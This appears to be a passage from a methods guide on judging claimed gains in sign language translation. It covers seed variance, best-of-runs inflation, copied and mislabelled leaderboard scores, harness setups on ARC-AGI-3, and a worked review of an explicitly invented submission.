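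Failing the test doesn't show that two systems are equal. The 95% interval for SignCL's gain on PHOENIX runs from −0.2 to 1.0, and for CiCo matching it runs from about −0.4 to 2.3. Both intervals include zero, but they also include gains that most authors would consider worth publishing. If the true gains and standard deviations match the measured ones, an 80% chance of detecting the gain would require about ten runs of each system for SignCL and about five for CiCo matching.

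The blog post *Statistical significance testing* (2020) recommends relying less on significance tests and looking instead for gains larger than the standard deviation or, ideally, for human evaluation. Human evaluation is sound advice, but the standard deviation rule is too lenient with three runs, since SignCL's gain of 0.38 is larger than both standard deviations and still is not significant under Welch's test.

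Three runs also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a measured value of 0.27 is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.14 to 1.7. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues write that SignCL's term made training more stable because scores varied less across seeds. The standard deviation did fall for ROUGE on PHOENIX, from 0.58 to 0.26, but for BLEU-4 it rose by 0.01 on both datasets. With three runs each, one standard deviation would have to be about six times the other for the difference to be significant.

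### Reporting the best of many runs

A team that trains the same system ten times and publishes the highest test score will report a better result than a typical run gives. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected excess depends only on the standard deviation and the number of runs:

| Runs | Excess with a standard deviation of 0.27 | Excess with a standard deviation of 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
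| 5 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 1.18 |

With the smaller standard deviation, taking the best of ten runs raises the score by more than SignCL's term did in the rebuild. With the larger one, it raises the score by about as much as CiCo matching did. Scores usually vary more across learning rates or batch sizes than across seeds, so picking the best of twenty settings can raise the score even more.

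Selecting on the development set is better because the test score is then a fair measure of the chosen copy. Someone who trains the system only once should still expect a somewhat lower score.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the expected best development score for each number of attempts. The researcher tries settings at random, keeps all the development scores, and estimates the average best score from n attempts as

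$$\hat{E}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\,\big(\hat{P}(V \le v)^n - \hat{P}(V < v)^n\big)$$

The sum runs over the observed scores v, and each probability is estimated as a share of those scores. Suppose four attempts scored 20, 21, 22 and 23. The expected score from one attempt is 21.5. With two attempts, the chance that the better one scores 23 is 1 − (3/4)², or 7/16. Weighting each of the four scores by its chance of being the better one, then adding, gives an expected best score of 22.1. A paper can plot the expected best score against the number of attempts without any extra training.

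Which of two models scores higher can depend on how many attempts each gets. In one experiment on classifying the sentiment of sentences, logistic regression, a simple statistical model, did better than a neural network when each had fewer than ten attempts, and the network did better with more. In another, it took 55 attempts and 18 days of computing on a graphics card before the expected score of a well-known question-answering model matched its published score. The original paper had reported neither the number of attempts nor the computing time.

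Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) found in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this estimate tends to be too low. In the example above, the formula gives 22.6 for four attempts, although the best of the four scores was 23, because it allows the same attempt to be drawn twice. Tang and colleagues derived an unbiased version, which is better when there are few attempts. Their criticism of the formula doesn't weaken the case for reporting the number of attempts.

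The number of tuning attempts affects what a reader can conclude from a comparison. If the winning system had more attempts than its rival, the extra tuning may be why it won, but if it had fewer, tuning it more wouldn't reverse the result. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference and found that 74% gave at least some of their best settings, but only 10% gave the number of attempts and 10% gave any information about the spread of scores.

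Reporting rules have become stricter since then. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the main language-processing conferences, uses a checklist to ask authors whether their paper makes clear if a result is a maximum, an average or a single run. The checklist is based partly on the one by Dodge and colleagues. Since EMNLP 2025, the conferences have published the completed checklist with each accepted paper (ACL Rolling Review, 2025), so readers can check the answers. Authors may still answer "no" and give a reason, and these rules don't cover computer vision conferences, where many sign language papers appear.

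### What a single-run score supports

A score without a "±" shows how one trained copy did on one set of sentences. To judge whether a lead could be luck, a reviewer can borrow a standard deviation from another study. If two systems were each trained once and both vary with a standard deviation of s, seeds alone would keep their difference within

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times s$$

in 95% of cases when the methods are equally good. With the rebuilt baseline's 0.27, this is 0.75 points, and the published leads of Sign2GPT, SignCL and FLa-LLM over GFSLT-VLP (1.08, 1.30 and 1.65) all exceed it. With the 0.63 from CiCo matching, the limit is 1.75 points and none of them does.

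Both standard deviations come from the same codebase and test set, and the reviewer has no good reason to prefer either. The original systems used different batch sizes, optimisers and language models, so their scores may vary more or less than either figure. A standard deviation measured on other systems is therefore a reason to ask for more runs, but it can't establish whether a lead is real or only noise.

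C²RL's lead of 5.31 points is less likely to be due to chance. It is far above both limits, and it remains larger than chance would explain after adding the uncertainty from the test sentences, which is about 2.9 points without pairing. Luck with the seed or the sentences is therefore a poor explanation, but the training recipe could still account for the lead.

Comparisons within a paper are easier to check because the authors have both systems' outputs. Ye and colleagues gained 1.49 points by adding SignCL to their retrained GFSLT-VLP, a difference that is also between the two limits. They could run a paired test on the existing translations in minutes, but they would have to train both systems again to find out how much the gain varies with the seed.

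## Reading tables that collect results from many papers

Authors usually build a results table by copying one from a recent paper and adding a row for their new system. Surveys merge several of these tables, and leaderboards add to one for years. Copying is practical because rerunning ten video systems can take months, and some of them have no public code. But each row comes from a separate experiment, and a table with one column of scores leaves out most of the differences between those experiments.

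### How a copied score travels

The gloss-free table for PHOENIX-2014T in *Continuous Bangla Sign Language Translation*, a bachelor's thesis by Akter and Arib (2025), is a typical example. It has eight rows of earlier results, seven of them copied from the original papers. The eighth lists a score of 10.19 for Joint-SLT, with a citation to *Sign Language Transformers*, the 2020 paper that introduced the system. The score comes from the later GASLT paper, which reports a rerun of Joint-SLT without glosses. Akter and Arib explain this in the text above the table. If someone copies the row without the explanation, readers will look for 10.19 in the wrong paper.

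The thesis also shows how missing rows can make a score look like a record. Akter and Arib report 19.75 BLEU-4 for their own system, 4.01 points above GASLT, and claim a new state of the art. GFSLT-VLP had scored 21.44 two years earlier but isn't in the table. GFSLT-VLP had also scored 11.00 on CSL-Daily, where Akter and Arib claim a record with 6.14.

That 6.14 looks wrong for another reason. The same row gives BLEU-2 as 11.67 and BLEU-3 as 6.45, and from these a reader can work out how the 4-gram precision compares with the 3-gram precision. The brevity penalty cancels:

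$$\frac{p_4}{p_3} = \frac{\text{BLEU-4}^4 \times \text{BLEU-2}^2}{\text{BLEU-3}^6} \approx 2.7$$

Every matching 4-gram contains a matching 3-gram, so 4-grams can match this much more often than 3-grams only if the outputs average fewer than four tokens. The sample translations in the thesis are longer than that, so either one of the numbers is a typo or the program didn't compute standard corpus BLEU. Few people would do this calculation for their own system, and even fewer would do it for a row they were copying.

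A score's label can also change when one paper copies it from another. Hamidullah and colleagues listed 28.39 as a score for translating glosses, but it is apparently the video score of a system called MMTLB. A 2026 survey lists the same score as a gloss-free result, although it also includes MMTLB among the systems that learn from glosses.

### How common copying is

The best count comes from Marie and colleagues, who read 769 machine translation papers published between 2010 and 2020 at the main conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They found the papers by searching titles for "MT" or "translation" and kept those that compared at least two systems.

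| Practice | 2010–2020 | 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU is the only evidence of quality | 74.3% | 82.1% |
| The paper compares its scores with copied ones | – | nearly 40% |
| The compared systems used different data | – | 38.5% |
| All of the above, without SacreBLEU or a significance test | – | 17.4% |

The last row represents 38 of the 218 papers from 2019 and 2020. It also helps to interpret the 38.5%, whose denominator the paper doesn't state. At most 87 papers copied scores, and 38.5% of those would be about 33, fewer than the 38 papers that had every fault. The 38.5% must therefore be a share of a larger group, presumably all 218 papers, which makes about 84. So nearly every paper that copied a score also compared systems trained or tested on different data.

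"Different" here includes even differences in tokenisation or in how a team split words into pieces. Marie and colleagues accept that the conclusions of such papers may be correct, but object that the experiments can't support them. Their count is a lower bound because they excluded doubtful cases.

Copying also helps explain why researchers keep using BLEU, because an author who copies a baseline's scores can compare systems only on the metrics that the older paper reported. Researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics in the same decade, but 89% of them never appeared in another translation paper at these conferences. Reviewers also push authors to report BLEU, and Marie and colleagues quote one who was "rather suspicious" of a paper because it reported METEOR without BLEU.

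These counts end in 2020 and don't cover computer vision conferences, so they aren't an estimate of how often sign language papers copy scores today. The survey did find that baselines had become stronger since the start of the decade.

### Three rows from a 2026 survey

Ni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Language Datasets at Scale*, catalogued 120 sign language datasets and collected published results into leaderboards. They have one leaderboard for gloss-based translation and another for gloss-free translation. Three systems appear in both lists for PHOENIX-2014T:

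| System | BLEU in the gloss-based list | BLEU in the gloss-free list |
|---|---|---|
| TwoStream-SLT | 26.71 | 28.95 |
| SLTUNET | 26.00 | 28.47 |
| MMTLB | 24.60 | 28.39 |

Both TwoStream scores belong to the same system, trained with human glosses. The lower score is for translating its predicted glosses, and the higher one is for translating its video features. A reader who trusted the labels would conclude that the systems in both lists gain two to four points by doing without glosses, which is wrong for TwoStream. The lists seem to separate systems by whether they produce glosses at test time, although Ni and colleagues define the second group as working without gloss supervision.

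The mistake affects the survey's comparison of the two approaches. Ni and colleagues write that gloss-free methods generally score lower but that the gap has narrowed, yet their highest gloss-free score on PHOENIX is 29.27 and their highest gloss-based score is 28.42. A reviewer would have to check the papers behind the top gloss-free rows, CV-SLT and MSKA-SLT, before believing that any system has passed 29 without glosses. One reason for doubt is that Rao and colleagues treated C²RL's 26.75 as the gloss-free score to beat in 2025, whereas the survey lists six "gloss-free" systems above it.

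The survey gives the correct PHOENIX score for C²RL but cites the paper on C²ST, which the survey also lists as a recognition system. In the CSL-Daily column, C²RL's published score of 21.61 appears in a row labelled C²ST. A reader who wanted to rerun C²RL would start with the wrong paper.

On the How2Sign leaderboard, SSVP-SLT ranks first of eight with 15.5 and FLa-LLM ranks last with 9.66. The leaderboard doesn't list SSVP-SLT's pretraining on YouTube-ASL. Without that pretraining, SSVP-SLT scores 7.0, which is lower than FLa-LLM, a model trained without outside signing videos.

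| Row in the survey | What the row leaves out |
|---|---|
| TwoStream-SLT, gloss-free, 28.95 | Human glosses in training, body keypoints as a second input, three translation networks combined |
| C²RL, gloss-free, 26.75 | 12-layer mBART, large batches, extra dropout, unnamed BLEU software |
| SSVP-SLT, How2Sign, 15.5 | Pretraining on a dataset about ten times as large |

None of the rows gives the number of training runs or a measure of spread. The gloss-based list has a column for input, where TwoStream's keypoints appear as "Skeleton", but the gloss-free list does not. Ni and colleagues ask researchers who build systems that generate signing from text to state the input, the type of supervision, any large-scale pretraining and the frame rate. Adding those four columns to their own translation leaderboards would have exposed the problems with TwoStream and SSVP-SLT.

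### Leaderboards since Papers with Code

For years, many researchers looked up the best score on a benchmark at Papers with Code, a free website that linked papers to their code and ranked systems. It had about 1,500 leaderboards, according to Coursera, and closed in July 2025. Its data are still available but don't include anything published since then. Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026) reports that Meta, the site's owner, shut it down and that the address now redirects to Trending Papers, a page on Hugging Face. That page helps people find popular papers and their code but doesn't replace the rankings.

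Several projects are trying to, including Codesota, which presents itself as a stricter successor. Another comes from Niels, a member of Hugging Face's open-source team, who uses AI agents to read papers and build leaderboards automatically. When he announced the project, he was still checking the results himself and had included only prominent papers that he already knew to be state of the art. This is a sensible way to start, but a table built this way has almost no record of what failed.

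Automation should reduce typing errors, such as a score in the wrong column, but it can't recover a setting that the paper never reported. The old site organised its leaderboards by task, dataset and metric, and a successor that uses only those three fields would still put TwoStream and GFSLT-VLP in the same list.

#### ARC-AGI-3

Language model leaderboards have the same weakness, and the effects can be larger. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a system has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tests models in two setups. In the standard setup, every model gets the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted setup, a model also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and software condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work.

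ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives that model's results in both setups, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports both for three newer models. The adapted score below for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. That source doesn't state the setup, but the score is far too high to be from the standard one.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
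| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 2.3 points in the adapted setup but trails it by 10.9 in the standard one. ARC Prize regards the two setups as measuring different things. The standard setup compares models under equal conditions, while the adapted one measures what a model can do with the tools its provider built for it. Both are reasonable, and a buyer may care more about the second. ARC Prize promised to label the setup on its leaderboard, but its results page has a single ARC-AGI-3 column with no setup label, which lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95%.

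TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how widely the comparison between 7.8% and 99.9% spread, including through TNW's own launch coverage. The 7.8% came from the standard setup and the 99.9% from the adapted one. In the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 to 62.7% for GPT-6, which is still a very large increase.

The setup's effect varies with the model and the reasoning level, so the remaining 37 points can't simply be credited to the setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) covers the same two features, retained reasoning and condensed conversations, on GPT-5.6. If the tripling also applies to ARC Prize's private test games, the features added about 16 points to the older model's score. For GPT-6 Astra, the adapted setup added 36 points at the maximum reasoning level and 80 at the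 low level, where the score rose from 17.5% to 98.0%. ARC Prize could measure this difference only because it ran the same model in both setups at every level.

### Five equations and eleven unknowns

With sign language systems, readers often want to know from a table how much a design choice is worth, such as a larger language model. Suppose five systems differ in ten settings, each with two options. The simplest model of their scores is

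$$y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{i1} + \dots + \beta_{10}\, x_{i,10}$$

where $y_i$ is the score of system i, and each $x$ is 1 if the system uses a setting and 0 if it doesn't. Each $\beta$ after the first is the number of points that the setting adds. The table provides five equations for eleven unknowns, so infinitely many sets of values fit the scores perfectly. More precise scores wouldn't help. The model also assumes that each setting adds the same number of points whatever the others are, which was false for GFSLT-VLP's pretraining and augmentation. Allowing every pair of settings to interact would add another 45 unknowns.

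The four systems in the running example that share an image network show the problem in practice. Compared with GFSLT-VLP and SignCL, both FLa-LLM and C²RL have a larger mBART, use Adam in the second stage and keep fewer frames. The first pair averages 22.09 BLEU-4 and the second 24.92, a difference of 2.83 points. Because the three settings always change together, the scores determine only the sum of their effects:

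| | Larger mBART | Adam | Fewer frames | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation 1 | 2.83 | 0 | 0 | 2.83 |
| Explanation 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Explanation 3 | 4.00 | −1.30 | 0.13 | 2.83 |

All three explanations fit the table equally well. We can reject the second because Chen and colleagues tested frame sampling within FLa-LLM and found a difference of only 0.13 points. We learn more about frame sampling from that one controlled experiment than from the four published scores. We still can't separate the effects of the other two settings from each other or from those of other differences between the pairs, such as the pretraining methods.

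### What more rows could add

With a hundred systems instead of five, a researcher could fit the same equation by regression, which finds the effects that come closest to explaining all the scores at once. This could be informative if teams had reported many different combinations of settings. A few papers with a large mBART trained with SGD, and a few with a small mBART trained with Adam, would start to separate the effect of model size from that of the optimizer. But researchers tend to copy all their settings from the codebase they start with. If the larger model was always trained with Adam, a hundred papers would be no more useful than four for separating the two effects.

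A better approach is to collect experiments that add or remove the same component within one paper. The regression then gets a separate starting level for each paper:

$$y_{ik} = \alpha_i + \beta x_{ik}$$

Here $y_{ik}$ is the score of version k in paper i, and $x_{ik}$ is 1 for versions with the component. The term $\alpha_i$ captures the effect of whatever the paper held constant, including its BLEU software, treatment of full stops, inputs and language model. The estimate of $\beta$ then depends only on differences between versions in the same paper.

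Even so, the result would be an average over particular systems. For CiCo matching, the 10.45-point and 0.98-point gains reported earlier average 5.7 points, which is far from both. Several results from one team also shouldn't count as independent, because they probably share code and habits.

#### Results that nobody published

Selective publication is harder to correct because unpublished results don't appear in the collected table. Suppose a new component has no effect, and many teams each train one system with it and one without. Each team publishes only if the component appears to add at least half a point. The table below gives the expected outcome for the smaller and larger standard deviations from the rebuilt systems, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

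| Standard deviation between runs | Share of teams that publish | Average published gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 10% | 0.68 |
| 0.63 | 29% | 1.06 |

A regression on the published papers would estimate a gain of 0.7 to 1.1 points from a useless component. Adding more papers of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but no closer to zero.

The bias can also go the other way. If papers get published mainly for high total scores, a weak idea may get published only when it was paired with a strong language model, while a good idea can be published with a weaker one. In a table that doesn't record the language model, the good idea would look less useful than it is. Nobody can tell from the published rows alone which bias is larger. Results from teams that committed to publishing before they ran the experiment would help, as would reproductions that report every method tested.

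### What a table is good for

A table can still give a reviewer a rough range of plausible scores. The gloss-free systems from 2023 onwards in the running example, together with RVLF, have published PHOENIX-2014T scores between 21 and 28. If a submission reports 45, the reviewer should look for a scoring error or test sentences in the training data. If its rerun of GFSLT-VLP scores 12, the baseline probably wasn't trained properly. Neither check requires the rows to be comparable to within a point or two.

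Tables can also show a trend when the test set and metric have stayed the same and the change is large. Published gloss-free scores on PHOENIX rose from 9.58 for NSLT in 2018 to 21.44 for GFSLT-VLP in 2023 and 27.86 for RVLF in 2025. Differences in the treatment of full stops and lucky random seeds can't plausibly account for a gain of 18 points, so the systems did get better at reproducing these references. The table can't show how much of the gain came from new training ideas and how much from larger language models. The order of neighbouring rows is much less reliable. For instance, the top five systems in the gloss-free list of Ni and colleagues are within 0.88 points of one another.

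A table may be most useful as a list of systems to rerun. The highest-scoring system isn't always the best choice, since C²RL has no public code. GFSLT-VLP and Sign2GPT do, and they differ enough in their pretraining and language models to be worth testing separately. An author who runs both and scores their output with the same script as the new system can do a paired significance test. For C²RL, the author can ask Chen and colleagues for their test translations.

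## Reviewing a claimed improvement, step by step

The submission in this section is invented, but the other systems and their scores are real. It presents a gloss-free system that takes video and body keypoints as input and generates German text with a 12-layer pretrained mBART decoder. Its new idea is a pretraining task in which the system learns to match short clips with their keypoints before it learns to translate. In a single training run, the system scored 24.1 BLEU-4 on PHOENIX-2014T with the signature `nrefs:1|case:mixed|eff:no|tok:13a|smooth:exp|version:2.5.1`.

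Their results table also has three copied scores: 21.44 for GFSLT-VLP, 22.74 for SignCL and 26.75 for C²RL. They write in the abstract that their pretraining "improves gloss-free translation by 2.66 BLEU-4 over GFSLT-VLP". That sentence combines a score claim (24.1 is higher than 21.44 under the same scoring), a system claim (the new system translates better) and a method claim (the pretraining caused the gain).

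### The five checks

| Check | What the paper shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | A full signature for the 24.1 | Whether the authors added a full stop; how the other teams scored |
| Test set | The words "standard split" | The length of the references in tokens; any metric besides BLEU-4 |
| Inputs and supervision | Video and keypoints, no glosses | What the keypoint estimator and the video encoder learned from |
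| Cause of the gain | A list of training settings | Any version without the new pretraining |
| Chance | One run | Other seeds, the number of earlier attempts, a significance test |

The signature rules out an unusual tokeniser or ignored capitals, but only for the new system's score. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues couldn't identify the program behind every copied score, but nlg-eval and SacreBLEU agree on PHOENIX text, so the main unknown is whether the scored text included full stops, which changes a score by about half a point. If only the new system was scored with them, its leads shrink from 2.66 and 1.36 points to roughly 2.2 and 0.9, and the order of the four systems stays the same. The score claim is probably true, though unverified. The other two claims are still open.

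"Standard split" should mean 642 references with 7,816 tokens, or 8,458 if full stops are counted. If the authors confirm one of those token counts, the score claim passes the second check too. The system claim gets weaker, because changing only the references in the PHOENIX audit moved one system by 4.10 points relative to another, and both of the submission's leads are smaller than that. For now, the evidence is that the new system reproduces the official references more closely, which may or may not mean that it translates better.

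The new system uses keypoints and the three older systems don't, but it can still be listed in a gloss-free table that allows outside models. The authors still have to confirm that neither the keypoint estimator nor the video encoder learned from glosses. If either did, the system belongs in a different table. The extra input doesn't affect the score claim, but it is the first rival explanation to the method claim, because the keypoints may have caused the improvement.

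The decoders also differ. GFSLT-VLP and SignCL use three layers of mBART, while the new system uses twelve. Among the systems with copied scores, only C²RL has a decoder of the same size, and it scores 2.65 points higher than the new system without using keypoints. This doesn't show that the new pretraining is useless, because C²RL also has its own pretraining, batch sizes and dropout. A reviewer can't subtract the decoder's share from the 2.66 points either, because its measured effect varies. The larger mBART added up to four points in C²RL's own experiments but only 0.34 in the rebuilt FLa-LLM. So far, nothing supports or contradicts the claim about the method.

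The last check is whether chance could explain the leads. The two standard deviations borrowed from the rebuilt systems imply that seeds alone could produce a difference of up to 0.75 or 1.75 points. The 2.66-point lead over GFSLT-VLP exceeds both limits, but the lead over SignCL exceeds only the smaller one. The choice of test sentences adds more uncertainty. If each system's score has a 95% interval of about ±2 points, the unpaired interval for a difference is ±2.8, slightly more than the lead over GFSLT-VLP. The 2.65-point deficit against C²RL is just as uncertain. A paired test would probably narrow both intervals. The system claim is plausible against GFSLT-VLP and undecided against SignCL.

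### The assessment

NeurIPS (2026), one of the main machine learning conferences, asks reviewers in its handbook for about three to five questions whose answers could change their opinion. If they suggest an experiment, they should explain which question it would answer. ACL Rolling Review wants criticisms specific enough for a chair to follow without reading the full paper. Instead of "missing recent baselines", for example, a reviewer should name the baselines. An assessment of the invented submission might read:

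> The authors report a complete SacreBLEU signature, and their score is higher than the published scores of GFSLT-VLP and SignCL by more than an added full stop is likely to explain. The main weakness is the claim that clip–keypoint pretraining improves translation by 2.66 points. GFSLT-VLP has no keypoint input and a 3-layer decoder, while this system has keypoints and a 12-layer decoder. Either difference might account for much of the gain, and no experiment in the paper separates them from the pretraining. The 1.36-point lead over SignCL comes from one run and could be due to the seed. C²RL's published score is higher than this system's, which is not a reason for rejection, but the abstract should not suggest that this system is the best. I have four questions. (1) Did you add a full stop to the outputs and references, and what is the full score line that SacreBLEU prints, including the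 reference length? (2) Does the lead over GFSLT-VLP hold in a paired test against a publicly released trained copy, using the official references and the 462 human translations from the PHOENIX audit? (3) What does your system score with two more seeds, and how many runs did you try before the reported one? (4) What does GFSLT-VLP's pretraining score with your encoder and decoder? I would raise my score if the answer to question 4 showed that the new pretraining is clearly better than the old one, or if you limited the claim to the complete system, in which case question 4 would become a suggestion.

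The reviewer can also offer a sentence that the present evidence supports:

> In a single training run, our gloss-free system with video, keypoints and a 12-layer mBART decoder scored 24.1 BLEU-4 on PHOENIX-2014T. We copied the published scores of GFSLT-VLP (21.44), SignCL (22.74) and C²RL (26.75). Those systems differ from ours in input and training, so the score differences do not measure the effect of our pretraining.

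This is less exciting than the original abstract, but no later rerun can make it false.

### Requests in order of cost

| Request | Extra work | Doubt that it settles | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the metric settings | One sentence and the score line | Whether the 24.1 includes a full stop and uses the right references | How the other teams scored |
| Rescore existing outputs | Minutes | How much the 24.1 depends on the full stop | Seeds, cause of the gain |
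| Release the outputs | One text file | Whether others can confirm the score | Seeds, cause of the gain |
| Train with two more seeds | Two training runs | Whether 24.1 was a lucky result | Cause of the gain |
| Retrain GFSLT-VLP with the same encoder and decoder | Three training runs | Whether the new pretraining is better than the old one in this setup | Whether it helps in other setups |

Rescoring is more useful if the authors also have a baseline's output. They can get this without any training by running the released copy of GFSLT-VLP. They can then do one paired test against the official references and another against the human translations. The result would apply only to one rebuilt copy of GFSLT-VLP, but it would be much better evidence for the system claim than the copied score of 21.44.

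The output file is easy to produce but can be hard to share during review. In 2026, NeurIPS limited each response to 10,000 characters and didn't let authors upload files with it. The 642 translations would take up roughly 50,000 characters. Authors are better off including them in the supplementary ZIP file when they submit. A reviewer who asks after submission should request the test results instead.

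Two more seeds would give the new system three runs, as many as the rebuilt GFSLT-VLP, which averaged 21.97. If the new system averaged more than about 23.3 under the same scoring, its lead would be significant in a Welch test even if its scores varied as much as CiCo matching's did. An average of 22.5 with that much variation would not be enough.

Only the last request tests the claim about the method. If the old pretraining scores 23.9 with the new encoder and decoder, most of the 2.66 points came from those parts or from the training settings, and the new pretraining adds little. If the old pretraining scores 21.5, the claim is well supported, provided the authors tried several learning rates for it and report how many they tried for each system.

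### The four-question scheme

Marie and colleagues proposed a quick way to judge an automatic evaluation in a machine translation paper. It consists of four yes-or-no questions, and each "yes" earns one point. They meant it for authors checking their own work and for programme committees.

| Question | The invented submission | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Do the authors use a metric that tracks human judgement better than BLEU, or a human evaluation? | BLEU-4 only | 0 |
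| Do they test for statistical significance? | No | 0 |
| Did they compute all the scores themselves or, if they copied some, did every score come from a tool that guarantees comparability? | Three copied scores, none known to come from SacreBLEU | 0 |
| If they claim that a method is better, did all systems use exactly the same preprocessed data? | Same sentence pairs, but different inputs and possibly different frame sampling | 0 |

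For the fourth point, Marie and colleagues ask for identical preprocessing, and the older systems never received keypoints. A lenient reader might still give the point because all four systems train on the same videos and sentences.

The authors could raise their total to three without training anything. They would get the first point by also reporting chrF, a character-based metric that SacreBLEU computes and that Marie and colleagues consider closer to human judgement than BLEU. They would get the second by running a paired test against the released GFSLT-VLP copy. If they withdrew the method claim, the fourth question would no longer apply, and they would get that point by default.

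Rewarding authors for narrowing a claim is sensible. The chrF point is less convincing here, since chrF also measures overlap with the presenters' sentences. The scheme also leaves out seeds, tuning and model size, so a paper could earn all four points while comparing a 12-layer decoder with a 3-layer one. Marie and colleagues acknowledge that following their guideline ensures a better evaluation but not a flawless one. The scheme is useful for finding papers that need a closer look, and they found many with it. By this measure, evaluation in the 769 papers they surveyed got worse between 2010 and 2020.

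### What reviewer guidelines ask for

The quotations below come from an April 2026 copy of ACL Rolling Review's reviewer guidelines and from the 2026 checklist and handbook of NeurIPS.

| Subject | ACL Rolling Review | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Baselines | Reviewers should point out "baselines that are not sufficiently well-tuned for a fair comparison" | Authors should provide scripts for "the new proposed method and baselines" and say which experiments the scripts omit |
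| Error bars | Ideally, at least the main results should have error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests | Authors state whether they report "error bars suitably and correctly defined" or other information about significance |
| Results below the best known | "SOTA results are neither necessary nor sufficient for a scientific contribution" | Area chairs, who oversee the reviews, should accept that "new approaches can't initially yield state-of-the-art competitive results" |

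Under the NeurIPS checklist, authors should state which source of variation their error bars capture, how they calculated them and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error, which is more detail than most papers give. They should also state whether the whole project, including failed experiments, used more computing than the reported experiments. For the invented submission, this information would help a reviewer judge whether the single run was really the first. ACL Rolling Review considers it a fault to report the best result from an unknown number of trials.

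Authors may answer "no" to a question on the NeurIPS checklist if they explain why, and NeurIPS gives heavy computing requirements as an example of a good reason for leaving out error bars. The submission's authors could therefore report one run without being rejected for it. But the first question on the checklist asks whether the claims in the abstract match the paper's contributions and scope, and NeurIPS warns that reviewers will not take a "no" there well. Leaving out error bars therefore limits what the authors can claim.

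The authors might reply that everyone copies scores on PHOENIX-2014T. Reviewers can then explain why the earlier practice was unsound, as the ACL guidelines suggest under "reliance on a bad precedent". Müller and colleagues had already advised sign language researchers not to compare their scores with ones from a different or unknown evaluation procedure.

Under the same guidelines, an extra experiment is only a suggestion unless the paper's claim depends on it, and the reviewer has to justify the request. Since May 2026, reviewers have been able to check their drafts with an optional tool, described in ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026). The tool covers ten common faults, including demands for extra experiments and complaints about results below the state of the art. It receives the review but not the submission, so it might flag the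 request to retrain GFSLT-VLP. The reviewer should keep the request as long as the method claim is in the abstract.

These rules change often. The April copy of the ACL guidelines lists 16 such faults, while the 25 May post about the tool refers to 17. Reviewers should read the current version before each assignment.

### Small budgets and closed code

Retraining video systems takes a lot of computing power, so a strict demand for reruns would favour groups with more graphics cards. NeurIPS reminds reviewers that authors may not have the computing power for large experiments at short notice. But the first three requests need no training, and answering them settles most doubts about the score claim. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues trained each rebuilt system on a single A100, a data-centre graphics card, and their code and trained models save other groups part of the work. A group that still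 can't do five more runs can publish the narrower claim.

One run isn't evidence about a method, even if the researchers had a small budget. If reviewers accepted the 2.66 points as the effect of the pretraining because a proper test was too expensive, other small groups might use their own limited computing time to build on an idea that doesn't work.

Even a rich group can't rerun C²RL, because its code is closed. Its authors may have had good reasons for not releasing the code, and NeurIPS accepts "no because the code is proprietary" as an answer in its checklist guidance. Reviewers shouldn't penalise a submission's authors who ask the C²RL team for its test translations and get no reply.

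Marie and colleagues' guideline would allow comparison with the copied 26.75 only if both teams had scored their output in exactly the same way. Removing the row would satisfy the guideline but leave the new system at the top of the table, which would mislead readers more than the copied score does. It is better to keep the row, mark it as copied and draw no conclusion from the size of the gap.

### Rejecting a paper because a copied score is higher

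Some reviewers make the opposite mistake and reject the submission because 24.1 is lower than 26.75. But 26.75 is a copied score, just like 21.44, so everything that makes 21.44 a weak baseline also makes 26.75 a weak standard for acceptance.

A lower score also doesn't show that the new idea is worse. If the clip–keypoint pretraining added two points in a controlled comparison, other teams could try it in stronger systems. Under the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines, better efficiency or new insight from evaluating existing methods also counts as original work. The submission might deserve acceptance if it matched GFSLT-VLP with a tenth of the training time.

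For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS generally treated papers that appeared online after 1 March as contemporaneous, so reviewers were not supposed to reject a submission because one of those papers had a higher score. C²RL appeared before that date, so the rule wouldn't excuse leaving it out.

The higher score does count against authors who claim to have the best system. Oh (2026), in *Position*, argues that state-of-the-art claims require state-of-the-art evidence, and this submission has neither that evidence nor the highest score in its own table. Deleting the phrase "state of the art" wherever it appears would fix this, and the reviewer can then judge the rest of the paper on its merits.
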